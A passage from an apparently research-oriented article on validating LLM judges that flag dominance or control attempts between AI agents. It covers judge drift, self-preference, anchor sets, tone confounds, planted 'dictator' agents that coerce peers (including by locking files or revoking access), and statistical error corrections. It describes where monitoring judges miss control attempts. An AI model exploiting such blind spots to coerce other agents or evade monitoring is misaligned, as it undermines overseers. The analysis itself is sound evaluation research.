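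Rewording a prompt can change a judge's results as much as rerunning it can. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tried a second prompt with the same meaning on 10 of the questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (25%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 49%). Each majority came from only 20 runs, so where a judge was almost evenly split, the verdict could have changed without any rewording. When Sunkavalli reworded the grading rubric, the order of the judges from harshest to most lenient stayed much the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but not in English (0.56).

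Replacing the judge with another model is a bigger change. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini had the same majority verdict on 22 of 29 questions, a kappa of 0.51. Each majority came from 50 runs, so random variation can explain little of the disagreement. In three of the seven disagreements, GPT-4.1-mini declared a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner, which suggests that they apply different thresholds of evidence. Two dominance judges could likewise differ on how firm a suggestion must be to count as a control attempt.

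### When a new version replaces the old one

A newer version of a model may label differently from the older one. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same student essays. The average grade shifted in all five pairs, and the largest shift was a drop of 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

The average grades of the study's 12 judges differed by up to 219 points, but their correlations with human grades ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56, so correlation would have given little warning of these differences. During the study, the provider also withdrew access to one of the older models, so Sunkavalli could not use it on the English essays.

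It would be convenient if newer judges were always stricter, because then one could plan for the change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this by having older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals. They describe a judge's score as

score = g(w · z + b)

where z is the judge's assessment of each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, w is the weight each criterion gets, b is the judge's general leniency, and g converts the result to the rating scale. Each part can change separately, and each change needs a different response:

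- If only b changes, all scores move up or down together. This is mostly what happened between Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, which became more lenient. Researchers can correct for it by having both versions score some of the same texts.
- If w changes, some proposals swap places, and no formula applied to the old scores can recover the new order. Researchers have to rescore everything with one version.
- If g flattens, the judge stops distinguishing good proposals from bad ones. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so researchers shouldn't use it for this task.

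The Mistral model's written comments remained specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would have noticed nothing wrong. The model also didn't have this problem when scoring code reviews. A dominance judge therefore needs to be checked against dominance labels on the relevant kind of transcript, since good results elsewhere could hide a failure like this.

Keeping the same judge version doesn't fully solve the problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model's behaviour changed under an identifier that Anthropic documents as fixed. One component of the bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The paper notes that users can fix the model's weights but not the provider's serving software, and recommends recording dates and repeating a set of reference items. *Auditing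 and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) treats its own kappas as measurements that hold for the dates on which the researchers used the models.

### Do judges favour their own relatives?

When a Claude model rates Claude agents highly, it may be lenient, or the agents may have done well. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy it is to confuse the two. In the study, four families of open models from 2024 judged each other's answers. A simple comparison of how each judge rated its own family and the others made the Qwen judge look strongly biased (16 points) and the Yi judge look neutral.

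However, the other judges also favored Qwen's answers and marked down Yi's. Qwen's answers won 62% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54% with the others, counting ties as half a win. Yi's won 50% with the Yi judge and 42% with the others. The Qwen and Yi judges therefore each favored their own family by about 8 percentage points, and this advantage ranged from 3 to 8 points across the four families. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this shrank the effect by 61%, so familiarity with a style may explain much of it.

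Several other tests found less self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reasoned that a judge may vote for its own wrong answer because the question is too hard and it is uncertain. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge voted for that. Such uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference in earlier experiments, though some bias remained. After controlling for quality and excluding two judges that gave most lists similar scores, Chae and colleagues found no general preference among judges for their own unlabeled lists. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no own-family effect in any of three model families.

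Of the 20 LLM judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 favoured their own answers, 9 disfavoured them and 3 were close to neutral.

The studies most like content analysis, in which judges apply written criteria, mostly find that judges favor their own model family. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, judges were modestly less likely to label an answer "Unacceptable" if it came from their own family. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), most judges gave their own family too much credit, but two Llama judges gave it too much on a programming benchmark and too little on a health benchmark. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges ranked their own family's medical answers 1.27 places higher than other judges did. That average includes judges' rankings of their own answers, so it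 may partly reflect a preference for their own text.

For dominance labels, it is unclear even whether a judge would flag more or fewer messages from models in its own family. Leniency would lead it to flag fewer, but it might flag more if it interprets those models' polite requests better than other judges do. The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark checked for family leniency and found none, but its check could have missed an effect of the size Awuni and colleagues report. Parikh found that differences between developers' models remained when he removed each developer's judges.

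A researcher can look for the effect by having judges from two families label the same messages. Suppose they flag these shares:

| | Messages by model X | Messages by model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from X's family | 10% | 20% |
| Judge from Y's family | 16% | 21% |

The first judge flags model X half as often as model Y, but this alone doesn't show bias, since X may really dominate less. Compared with the second judge, the first flags X 6 percentage points less often but Y only 1 point less often. Neither the models' behaviour nor a judge's general strictness explains this 5-point difference. The first judge could be too easy on X, the second could be too hard on X, or each could be too easy on the model it is related to. To find out, people would have to label some of the messages on which the judges disagree, without seeing which model wrote them.

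### What should trigger a new check

The right check depends on whether the judge or the transcripts changed. For changes in the judge, *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends an anchor set, a collection of items that stays fixed along with its human labels. If the judge's labels on these items shift more than they do between ordinary reruns, the change must come from the judge.

The anchor set can't show whether the judge scores new agents correctly. Suppose an operator installs new agents and the share of flagged messages jumps from 5% to 12%, while the judge's labels on the anchor set stay the same. The judge hasn't changed, but the new agents may dominate more, or they may write in a way that the judge misreads. Only human labels on the new messages can distinguish these explanations.

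| What changed | What to check |
|---|---|
| Judge model or version | Anchor set, before the new judge scores anything else |
| Prompt wording, temperature or amount of context | Anchor set, with the old and new settings |
| Nothing that anyone announced | Anchor set, on a regular schedule |
| Codebook | New human labels for the anchor set, then the judge |
| Model behind the agents | Human labels on new messages from that model |
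| Task, tools, roles or team size | Human labels on new messages from that setting |
| Sudden jump or fall in the share of flags | Anchor set first, then new messages if it shows no change |

Anchor sets can be fairly small. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, though detecting the smallest change would have taken about 100. Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 calls to the judge. They check first for scores bunched on one value, then for changes in ranking larger than those between two runs of the same version, and then for an overall shift in scores. For dominance, the set should contain plenty of dominating messages, including subtle ones, because a random sample would have too few to show a fall in recall.

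Small anchor sets work because both judge versions label the same messages. Suppose a set has 100 dominating messages, and the old judge finds 60 of them while the new one finds 50. If each judge had labeled a separate sample, a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. But if both labeled the same messages, and the new judge missed 14 that the old one found and found only 4 that the old one missed, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

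The size of a change measured on an anchor set may differ on other messages. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on their anchor set but by only 0.11 on a larger pool of proposals, a difference small enough to be chance. An anchor set is therefore better for detecting that a judge has changed than for correcting its scores.

Checking new agents takes more work, since people have to label new messages each time. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to find difficult texts, and the same method can help people decide where to start. If two judges disagree much more often on the new agents' messages than on the old agents' messages, there is good reason to label a sample soon. If they don't, people should still label some messages that neither judge flagged, because both judges may have missed the same sign of dominance,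 such as a locked file.

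## Can a judge agree with people and still not measure dominance?

A judge can stay stable on an anchor set and match fresh human labels while responding to something other than dominance. The argument runs as follows:

1. Agreement shows that the judge and the human coders gave the same labels to the tested messages.
2. The labels can match because of a cue that usually accompanies control, such as an imperative or a blunt tone. The judge may respond only to the cue, and the coders may do so too.
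3. Labels that follow a cue are wrong wherever the cue and the control come apart.
4. Agreement alone therefore doesn't establish that the judge measures dominance.

Suppose coders label 200 messages correctly and find 20 dominating ones. Of these, 18 are blunt, and so are 5 of the other 180. A judge that flags every blunt message and nothing else would have a kappa of 0.82 with the coders, above Krippendorff's cut-off of 0.80. If the agents were always polite, the same judge would flag nothing, no matter how many orders and lockouts the transcripts contained.

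Cues like this are common in the data that researchers use to validate judges. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple classifiers that use only surface features of two answers, such as length, punctuation and formatting. On four public sets of paired answers, these classifiers picked the preferred answer 55% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The highest figure, 67.4%, was for the human votes in MT-Bench. The best judge that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench matched 85% of the votes that weren't ties. If the two figures cover similar pairs, the classifier's gain over guessing is about half the best judge's. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the voters liked length itself or something else that correlates with surface features.

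The same check would take little work for dominance. A researcher could train a small classifier on message length, imperatives and the word "please", and test how well it predicts the human labels. If the classifier reaches a kappa of 0.70 against those labels, a judge's kappa of 0.75 is weak evidence that the judge detects control.

### What trained coders add

A defender of agreement can reply that trained coders label messages using a codebook that defines a control attempt, rather than by tone. They have practised on hard cases, and ideally they can read the action log. Their labels are then evidence of which messages are control attempts, and a judge that reproduces those labels shares some of their validity.

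This is right, within limits. In the example above, control and bluntness don't coincide in seven messages: the two polite control attempts and the five blunt but harmless messages. The judge that flags bluntness gets all seven wrong, so a judge that gets them right doesn't depend on tone alone. This test works only because the coders had labelled those messages by the definition.

But only seven of the 200 messages can distinguish the two judges. Agreement is good evidence of validity only to the extent that the sample contains polite orders, blunt status reports and other messages where the usual cues mislead. Training the coders better doesn't add such messages or guarantee that the coders share one concept.

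### Two judges at 0.73, three coders at 0.13

Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, scored replies that therapists and language models gave to clients who argued against changing a habit, such as heavy drinking. One of their codes, goal persistence, ranges from 0 for a reply that abandons the subject of change to 3 for one that stays on it and opens the way to a concrete next step. Goal persistence is hard to score for much the same reason as dominance, because a counsellor can steer a client gently or by lecturing, and the score is meant to reflect only the steering.

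Two judges from different model families had a weighted kappa of 0.73 with each other on this code. Three people with two years of counselling training then scored 96 replies, and their average kappa was 0.13. Two of them agreed fairly well (0.65), but the third had a kappa of −0.18 with one and −0.08 with the other. The third coder gave high scores to pushy replies, which Chen, Shen and Tang describe as confusing persistence with pushiness.

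With an earlier version of the rubric, the judges' weighted kappa was only 0.45. The researchers then told the judges to give a score of 2 or more only if they could quote the words that kept the discussion of change going. Agreement rose to 0.73, although on a different set of replies. The new rule is evidently easier to apply consistently, but agreement between two judges following the same rule can't show whether persistence consists of quotable words.

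The judge had a kappa of 0.38 with the median of the three coders. The third coder alone doesn't explain this low agreement, because the judge's kappas with the other two were 0.31 and 0.42, while those two had a kappa of 0.65 with each other. The instructions may explain part of the gap, since the coders received a plain-language summary of the rubric and the judges received a step-by-step procedure. Whatever its cause, the gap was not apparent from the 0.73.

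*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for analyses of human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, three judges had an alpha of 0.41 with each other, while three human annotators had 0.09. Each judge's correlation with the annotators' average score was between 0.16 and 0.33. The annotators disagreed so much that even a perfect judge would probably correlate with their average at only about 0.5, so these low correlations don't prove the judges wrong. However, the human scores are too noisy to validate the judges, and the judges' agreement with each other can't replace a human standard.

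### Evidence other than agreement

Developers of psychological tests have long asked for several kinds of evidence that a score measures what its name suggests, and each kind has a counterpart for a dominance judge.

Content evidence concerns whether the codebook and the test sample cover the whole concept. Ayres and Miura began their assessment of relational control coding by comparing each scheme with the theory behind it. For agents, a researcher could list the ways one agent can control another, including orders, suggestions, locked files and revoked access, then check that the codebook has a rule for each and the sample has examples of each. If the sample has no cases of locked files or revoked access, even a high kappa provides no content evidence for the judge's scores on them.

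Convergent evidence is a match with a different measure of the same concept, and discriminant evidence is the absence of a match with measures of other concepts. The terms come from a 1959 paper by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, which Ayres and Miura cite. Suppose a judge scores 40 agents for dominance, and a script uses the action log to count how often other agents change course after each agent's messages. If the scores and counts correlate at 0.4, that is modest convergent evidence. But if the judge's dominance scores correlate at 0.8 with its own scores for bluntness, both sets of scores are probably measuring bluntness.

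As well as confusing bluntness with dominance, a judge could easily treat the longest message as the most dominant. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues studied a representative agent that makes a final decision after hearing its peers. They varied the number of opponents, their relative intelligence, the length of their arguments and their rhetorical style. They list a "dominant speaker effect" among the effects they studied, and apparently used argument length to produce it. In the voice experiments by Kim and colleagues, though, the model that talked more was slightly less successful at getting permission.

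Predictive evidence connects the scores to something outside the text. *An analysis of request-centered relational communication within behavioral consultation* compared control codes for school psychologists' consultations with consultees' satisfaction and whether the client's behaviour changed. Heatherington likewise compared relational control codes with listeners' impressions. With agents, dominance scores from the first half of a transcript should help predict whose plan is in the shared code at the end.

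The counselling study shows that a predictive test can succeed for one code and be ambiguous for another. The judge also scored attunement, which is how well a reply reflects the client's position and respects their freedom to choose. Therapists' replies averaged 1.56 in sessions that experts had rated as good and 0.49 in poor ones. This is solid evidence for the attunement score, even though the judge's kappa with the coders' consensus was only 0.54. For goal persistence, the averages were 1.66 in good sessions and 1.95 in poor ones. Poor counsellors may really persist more, but a judge that scored pushiness as persistence would produce the same result.

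### Changing the tone without changing the control

The most direct way to separate two things that usually occur together is to vary them independently. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* did this for judges that assess whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. The researchers made some edits that should leave the verdict alone, such as reordering clauses, and others that should change it, such as deleting a hedge. They then calculated two rates:

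invariance = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

sensitivity = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

A judge needs both invariance and sensitivity, since one that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity. Across seven judges, average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity was 0.319. The judges detected a deleted hedge only 21% of the time. These were all fairly small or cheap models, and the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a sensitivity of 0.561. The researchers also set each judge's threshold to keep invariance at 0.90 or above, and a looser requirement would have raised sensitivity. Even so, all seven would have looked excellent on a test that measured only invariance.

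For dominance, a researcher could take a real message and write four versions of it:

| | Tries to control | Leaves the decision to Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "Drop the cache work. Fix the login bug first." | "Take the cache work or the login bug first. Your call, I don't care." |
| Polite | "Thanks for all your work on this! Please drop the cache work and fix the login bug first." | "Thanks for all your work on this! Please take the cache work or the login bug first, whichever you prefer." |

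Moving up or down the table changes politeness and holds control fixed, so the label should stay the same. Moving left or right changes control and holds politeness fixed, so the label should change. All four versions contain an imperative, which prevents a judge from succeeding by grammar alone. The expected results for some simple judges are:

| What the judge flags | Invariance to tone | Sensitivity to control |
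|---|---|---|
| Blunt messages | 0% | 0% |
| Imperatives | 100% | 0% |
| Nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Control attempts | 100% | 100% |

The judge that flags blunt messages had a kappa of 0.82 on the 200 messages, but here it gets the worst possible result.

An ordinary test set in which the dominating messages are no blunter than the others may not be enough. RewardBench's designers did something similar with length in their set of paired answers, ensuring that preferred answers were not longer than rejected ones. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that the rule "choose the shorter answer" is consequently right on 59.7% of the pairs. The designers of another set, RM-Bench, wrote each answer in three styles and crossed them, and the surface classifier scored only 54.7% there. Crossing tone with control in all four combinations follows the same principle.

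The rewriting is hard because an edit meant to be harmless can change the meaning. In the study of scientific claims, a model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which the researchers had intended as filler. Three human annotators, who didn't know which sentence had been edited, often judged that the padding made the claim stronger. Only 96 of the 190 edits passed both their review and the researchers' rules. Courtesy can also change the force of an order. "Please fix the login bug first, if you have time" is more polite than the original, but it also gives Coder a reason not to do it.

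People who don't know the purpose of each rewrite should therefore judge whether the control changed, and researchers should drop the pairs on which these raters disagree. If people regularly find any polite order less controlling, tone is part of what they mean by dominance, and researchers have to decide in the codebook whether it counts. The models that write, check and judge the versions should come from different families. With 100 original messages, a sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

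Control by accomplished fact needs a different edit, in which the researcher keeps the message "I've already merged the cache branch and locked the file" and changes the log. In one version the software locks every file after a merge, and in the other Reviewer locks it by hand just after Planner insists on the login bug. A judge that reads the log should change its label between versions. The test would also show how much accuracy a judge loses when it sees only the chat, since the chat is the same in both versions and it can't tell them apart.

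### Planting a dictator

Researchers can also plant dominance in a whole conversation by instructing one agent to take control, and then check whether a score responds. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues did this for debates between agents in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (ICML 2026). The agents played US senators discussing political statements or stakeholders discussing city planning in Miami. Each agent took a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read the others' positions and reasons, and could then revise its own, for up to five rounds.

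The study's measure of dominance, influence asymmetry, doesn't require anyone to label messages as dominating. An agent earns credit whenever another agent moves closer to the position it held in the previous round:

I(a) = Σ q(b, t) × [1 if |x(b, t) − x(a, t−1)| < |x(b, t−1) − x(a, t−1)|, otherwise 0]

The sum covers every other agent b and every round t after the first. Here x is an agent's position, and q is a score from 0 to 1 for how well agent b justified its message. Each agent's share of the total influence is p(a) = I(a) ÷ ΣI, and

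asymmetry = 1 − H ÷ log A, where H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

A is the number of agents. H, the entropy, is largest when influence is evenly spread. Asymmetry is therefore 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if one agent has all of it.

Suppose Planner, Coder and Reviewer debate whether to fix the login bug first:

| | Position in round 1 | Position in round 2 | Reasoning score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
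| Planner | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Coder | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Reviewer | −2 | −1 | 0.6 |

Coder and Reviewer both move closer to Planner's 2, so Planner's influence is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Reviewer also moves closer to Coder's earlier 0, which gives Coder 0.6. Nobody moves closer to Reviewer. The shares are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the entropy is 0.61, and asymmetry is 1 − 0.61 ÷ 1.10, or 0.44.

Coder gets 30% of the influence here even if Reviewer never read Coder's message, because the formula assigns influence to every agent that stands in the direction of the move. The shares also depend on reasoning scores from an LLM judge. If the judge gave Reviewer's message 0.1 instead of 0.6, the shares would be 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and asymmetry would rise to 0.70 even though every agent moved as before.

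The weighting also fits dominance poorly. An agent that gives in with just "OK, switching now" has offered almost no reasoning, so its concession counts for almost nothing. If every agent that yielded did so with a score of 0, the shares would be 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The weights make sense for measuring influence within reasoned debate among equals, which is what Pitre and colleagues want to do, but they would be much less useful to an operator looking for coercion.

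To test the measure, the researchers prompted one GPT-4o agent to dominate the political debates. They scored balance of influence as the inverse of asymmetry, so that higher is better, and calculated how far each measure fell relative to its normal value:

| What the researchers planted | Fall in inverse asymmetry |
|---|---|
| One agent that dominates | 0.83 |
| Agents that agree without evidence | 0.42 |
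| Early collapse to one view | 0.24 |
| Agents that keep switching views | 0.11 |
| Agents that ignore each other | 0.07 |
| Agents that never change position | 0.05 |

The fall of 0.83 is proportional, so a score of 0.78 would drop to about 0.13. The dictator affected the study's other process measures much less, lowering engagement by 0.26, balance by 0.29 and responsiveness by 0.34. This one experiment provides both convergent and discriminant evidence, which no comparison with human labels could have provided. The 0.42 is a weakness, because agents that agree too readily make a debate look partly dominated even if no agent tries to dominate it.

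The test was also easier than it might appear, because the researchers confirmed that the planted behaviour had occurred by inspecting how the agents' positions changed over the rounds, and the formula uses those same positions. A dictator that moved no one, or that got its way by locking a file, might not have counted as a successful plant. The result shows that the formula detects overt domination of the kind it defines.

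Pitre and colleagues then compared the measure with human preferences. Three annotators chose the debate with the better deliberation in each of 60 pairs per subject, agreeing with a kappa of 0.73. They preferred the debate with less asymmetry in 65% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject and the models. An LLM judge's scores matched their preference in 56% to 63%. With 60 pairs, a rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 12 points, but asymmetry matched the annotators more often than the judge did in all eight comparisons, by 9 to 13 points.

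This comparison doesn't show that the formula detects dominance better than an LLM judge, because the judge rated each debate's overall quality and wasn't asked which agent dominated. The annotators also chose the better debate overall, and fairness of influence was only one of several things they considered. Asymmetry itself depends on an LLM's scores for reasoning, so it is more a different way of using an LLM judge than an alternative to one. In a fairer comparison, the judge and the annotators would both identify which agent dominated each debate, and some debates would include a planted dictator known to the researchers.

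### Who gives in depends on the listener

Even perfect labels can support a wrong conclusion about dominance, because a speaker's score also depends on how readily the other party gives in.

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) measured how much one model's answer influences another's. A listener model classified a text, for example as sarcastic or literal, then saw a speaker model's opposite answer and explanation, and answered again. The researchers repeated this ten times per text and calculated how far the probability of the listener's answer shifted towards the speaker's, from 0 for no effect to 1 for a complete reversal.

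Average shifts varied more between listeners (a standard deviation of 0.19) than between speakers (0.10). Gemma 27B was the most compliant listener on all three tasks, with average shifts of 0.78 to 0.89. GPT-OSS 20B averaged only 0.28 on sarcasm. Confidence did not prevent Gemma from shifting, since it gave the same answer every time on 99.95% of the sarcasm texts when it worked alone.

Suppose Planner sends the same ten orders to two versions of Coder, and the first accepts eight while the second accepts three. Every label is correct, and Planner's dominance is 0.8 with the first version and 0.3 with the second. Both scores describe their pairs accurately, but it would be a mistake to report 0.8 as a property of the model behind Planner. To learn about that model, researchers have to give it the same set of partners as the models they compare it with.

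The speaker does matter somewhat. When Laustsen and colleagues swapped the two models' answers and explanations, so that each received its own reasoning presented as its peer's, Llama 70B became harder to persuade and GPT-OSS 20B easier. Both gave more weight to GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning, whichever model presented it. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) likewise found that most of a peer's influence comes from its reasoning. But relabelling the same text as the listener's own had about 40 times the effect of moving it to another position in the prompt, so who the text is attributed to also matters.

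These classification experiments used a single exchange and compressed open-weight models. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested newer models as auditors while a partner, a peer, a client's finance chief or an outside reviewer challenged their estimates. The peer moved the estimate in every setup except Astra's. The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus yielded to pressure for more conservative estimates, but almost never to pressure for the figure that management wanted. The same finance chief could therefore look dominant or powerless with the same auditor, depending on which way it pushed the estimate.

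A listener may also change its answer when no speaker is pressing it to. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026), six small open models answered quiz questions, then saw a wrong answer asserted six times and answered again. They abandoned 79.4% of their correct answers when the assertions came from a panel of experts and 66.5% when the assertions had no source, compared with 10.3% when the prompt only asked them to double-check. Most of the apparent deference to experts was therefore a response to repeated text.

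Orders may work differently from quiz answers, but researchers can easily add the same control. Before crediting Planner with Coder's switch to the login bug, they could put "login bug first" into Coder's context without naming a sender and see how often Coder still switches.

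## How do judge errors change conclusions about which agents dominate?

Even with comparable partners and good controls, a study of dominance usually counts labels from a judge, and some of those labels are wrong. The errors carry over into every rate and ranking that researchers calculate. For a yes-or-no label, the effect on a rate is

observed rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

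The first term covers the dominating messages that the judge finds, and the second covers its false alarms.

The judge in the 200-message table has a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.044. If 10% of one team's messages are dominating, the judge labels about 10% as dominating, of which 6% are correct detections and 4% are false alarms. If 30% of another team's messages are dominating, it labels about 21%, of which 18% are correct detections and 3% are false alarms. The measured difference between the teams is therefore about twofold, when the true difference is threefold. The first team's figure is right only because misses and false alarms happen to cancel at that rate. If nobody on a team dominated anyone, the judge would still label 4.4% of its messages as dominating.

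Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

For the second team, this is (0.211 − 0.044) ÷ (0.60 − 0.044), or 30%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval. Lacy and colleagues describe a correction for keyword searches that uses the share of flags that are correct, which changes with prevalence. Recall and the false positive rate need not change, so the Rogan-Gladen correction can still work in a corpus with many more dominating messages, provided the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes there.

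The corrected rate is only as accurate as the error rates used to compute it. With 20 dominating messages in the test, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 81%. The second team's corrected rate would be 48% at the lowest recall and 22% at the highest, even if everything else were known exactly. The formula can also give impossible rates. If the judge flagged 3% of a third team's messages, the corrected rate would be about −3%, which suggests that the judge raises fewer false alarms on that team than it did in the test.

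### One judge, two styles

So far the judge's error rates have been the same for every agent. Now suppose that one agent is blunt and another is polite, and that 20% of each agent's messages are dominating. The judge detects 60% of the blunt agent's dominating messages and 30% of the polite agent's, and it wrongly labels 4.4% of each agent's other messages as dominating.

| | Blunt agent | Polite agent |
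|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Rate the judge reports | 15.6% | 9.6% |
| Corrected with the average recall, 0.45 | 27.4% | 12.6% |
| Corrected with each agent's own recall | 20% | 20% |

The blunt agent appears to dominate about 1.6 times as often as the polite agent, although their true rates are equal. The judge's errors can even reverse the ranking. If the polite agent's true rate were 30%, the judge would report 12.1%, still below the blunt agent's 15.6%.

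A pooled kappa can't show whether a judge misses more dominance in one agent than in the other. If researchers test the judge on 1,000 messages from each agent and combine the results, kappa is 0.47. A judge with a recall of 0.45 for both agents would produce the same four counts and the same kappa, but it would report dominance in 12.6% of each agent's messages and correctly rank the agents as equal. A judge that is lenient towards its own model family could produce the same pattern as politeness does here.

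The third row of the table shows that a correction can widen a false gap between the agents. A correction that uses the same recall for both agents divides the gap by recall minus the false positive rate. That difference is 0.41 here, so the gap grows from 6 points to almost 15.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this also happens with real judges. Mistral Large marked two models' answers to biology exam questions that had an answer key. According to the key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, Gemma was 33 points behind, and the entire 95% interval, from 19 to 49 points behind, favored the wrong model.

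The error arose because the judge marked Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Giving each model its own Rogan-Gladen correction removed the confident error, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points worse to 53 points better. The interval was this wide because the correction divides by J, which magnifies sampling error when J is close to zero.

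In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini predicted which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. When people had not chosen Claude Opus 4's answer, the judge still chose it 26% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56% of the time against Qwen3-235B. Each rate comes from fewer than 50 human-labelled comparisons, so the real difference could be much smaller or larger.

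Researchers who compare agents should therefore report recall and the false positive rate separately for each agent's underlying model. Fiedler also recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and warns that a small difference is not enough to justify a shared correction. For example, a judge could have a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.10 for one agent, and 0.70 and 0.20 for another. J is 0.50 for both, but if both agents' true rates are 20%, the measured rates would be 20% for the first and 30% for the second.

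Estimating a judge's error rates separately for each agent takes many human labels. To estimate recall to within 10 points, humans must label about 92 dominating messages per agent, which means labeling about 460 random messages if a fifth of them are dominating. A comparison of ten agents would need about 4,600 human labels.

Unequal errors can also distort the share of an agent's control attempts that others accept. A reply such as "OK, switching now" makes the previous message easier to recognise as an order. Suppose five of an agent's ten control attempts succeed, and the judge finds all five successes but only two of the failures. The agent's dominance is really 0.5, but the judge's labels give 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71.

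### Correcting with a random sample

Researchers don't have to estimate recall and the false positive rate at all. They can measure directly how far the judge's rate differs from the human rate on a random sample, and subtract the difference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this approach *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For a simple rate the estimator is

corrected rate = J₁ − (J₂ − H)

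where J₁ is the share of messages the judge flags in a large set without human labels, J₂ is the share it flags in a small random sample, and H is the share that people flag in that same sample.

Suppose the judge scores 10,000 messages from each of the two agents, and people label a further 500 from each, drawn at random from the same transcripts. By the luck of the draw, the polite agent's sample contains 110 dominating messages and the blunt agent's contains 92:

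| | Blunt agent | Polite agent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate in the 10,000 (J₁) | 15.6% | 9.6% |
| Judge's rate in the 500 (J₂) | 14.6% | 10.0% |
| Human rate in the 500 (H) | 18.4% | 22.0% |
| Corrected rate | 19.4% | 21.6% |

Both corrected rates are close to the true 20%, and both are closer than the human sample alone. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of judge's label minus human label ÷ 500 + variance of judge's label ÷ 10,000)

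For the blunt agent, the judge missed 37 of the 92 dominating messages and raised 18 false alarms. The two variances are 0.109 and 0.132, which gives a margin of 3.0 points. For the polite agent the margin is 3.7 points. The corrected difference between the agents is therefore 2.2 points, plus or minus 4.7, so there is no evidence that either dominates more. The raw labels had put the blunt agent ahead by 6 points with a margin of only 0.9, because that margin reflects the number of messages and ignores the judge's mistakes. (All these margins treat messages as independent.)

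The judge was of limited help here. With the 500 human labels alone, the margins would have been 3.4 points for the blunt agent and 3.6 for the polite one. So the judge saved the equivalent of about 150 human labels for the first agent and slightly worsened the estimate for the second. *PPI++* (2023) avoids such losses by adjusting how much weight the judge gets:

corrected rate = H + λ × (J₁ − J₂)

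A λ of 1 gives the original estimator, and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. The best value for the polite agent is about 0.47, which reduces the margin to 3.4 points. A much better judge, with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.01, would reduce it to about 1.7 points. Without a better judge, reaching that margin would take more than 2,000 human labels.

The corrected rate is valid however bad the judge is, as long as the 500 messages are a random sample of the transcripts being studied. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the judge's labels must also be independent of the data used for the correction. If researchers tune the judge's prompt on the 500 messages, the correction will be too small.

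### Uneven samples and regressions

Researchers often want to label some kinds of messages more heavily, or to relate dominance to several things at once, such as an agent's model, its role and the size of its team. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for this. A statistical model first predicts each message's human label from the judge's label and any other useful information. Each message then gets a pseudo-label:

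pseudo-label = prediction, if nobody labelled the message

pseudo-label = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ sampling probability, if somebody did

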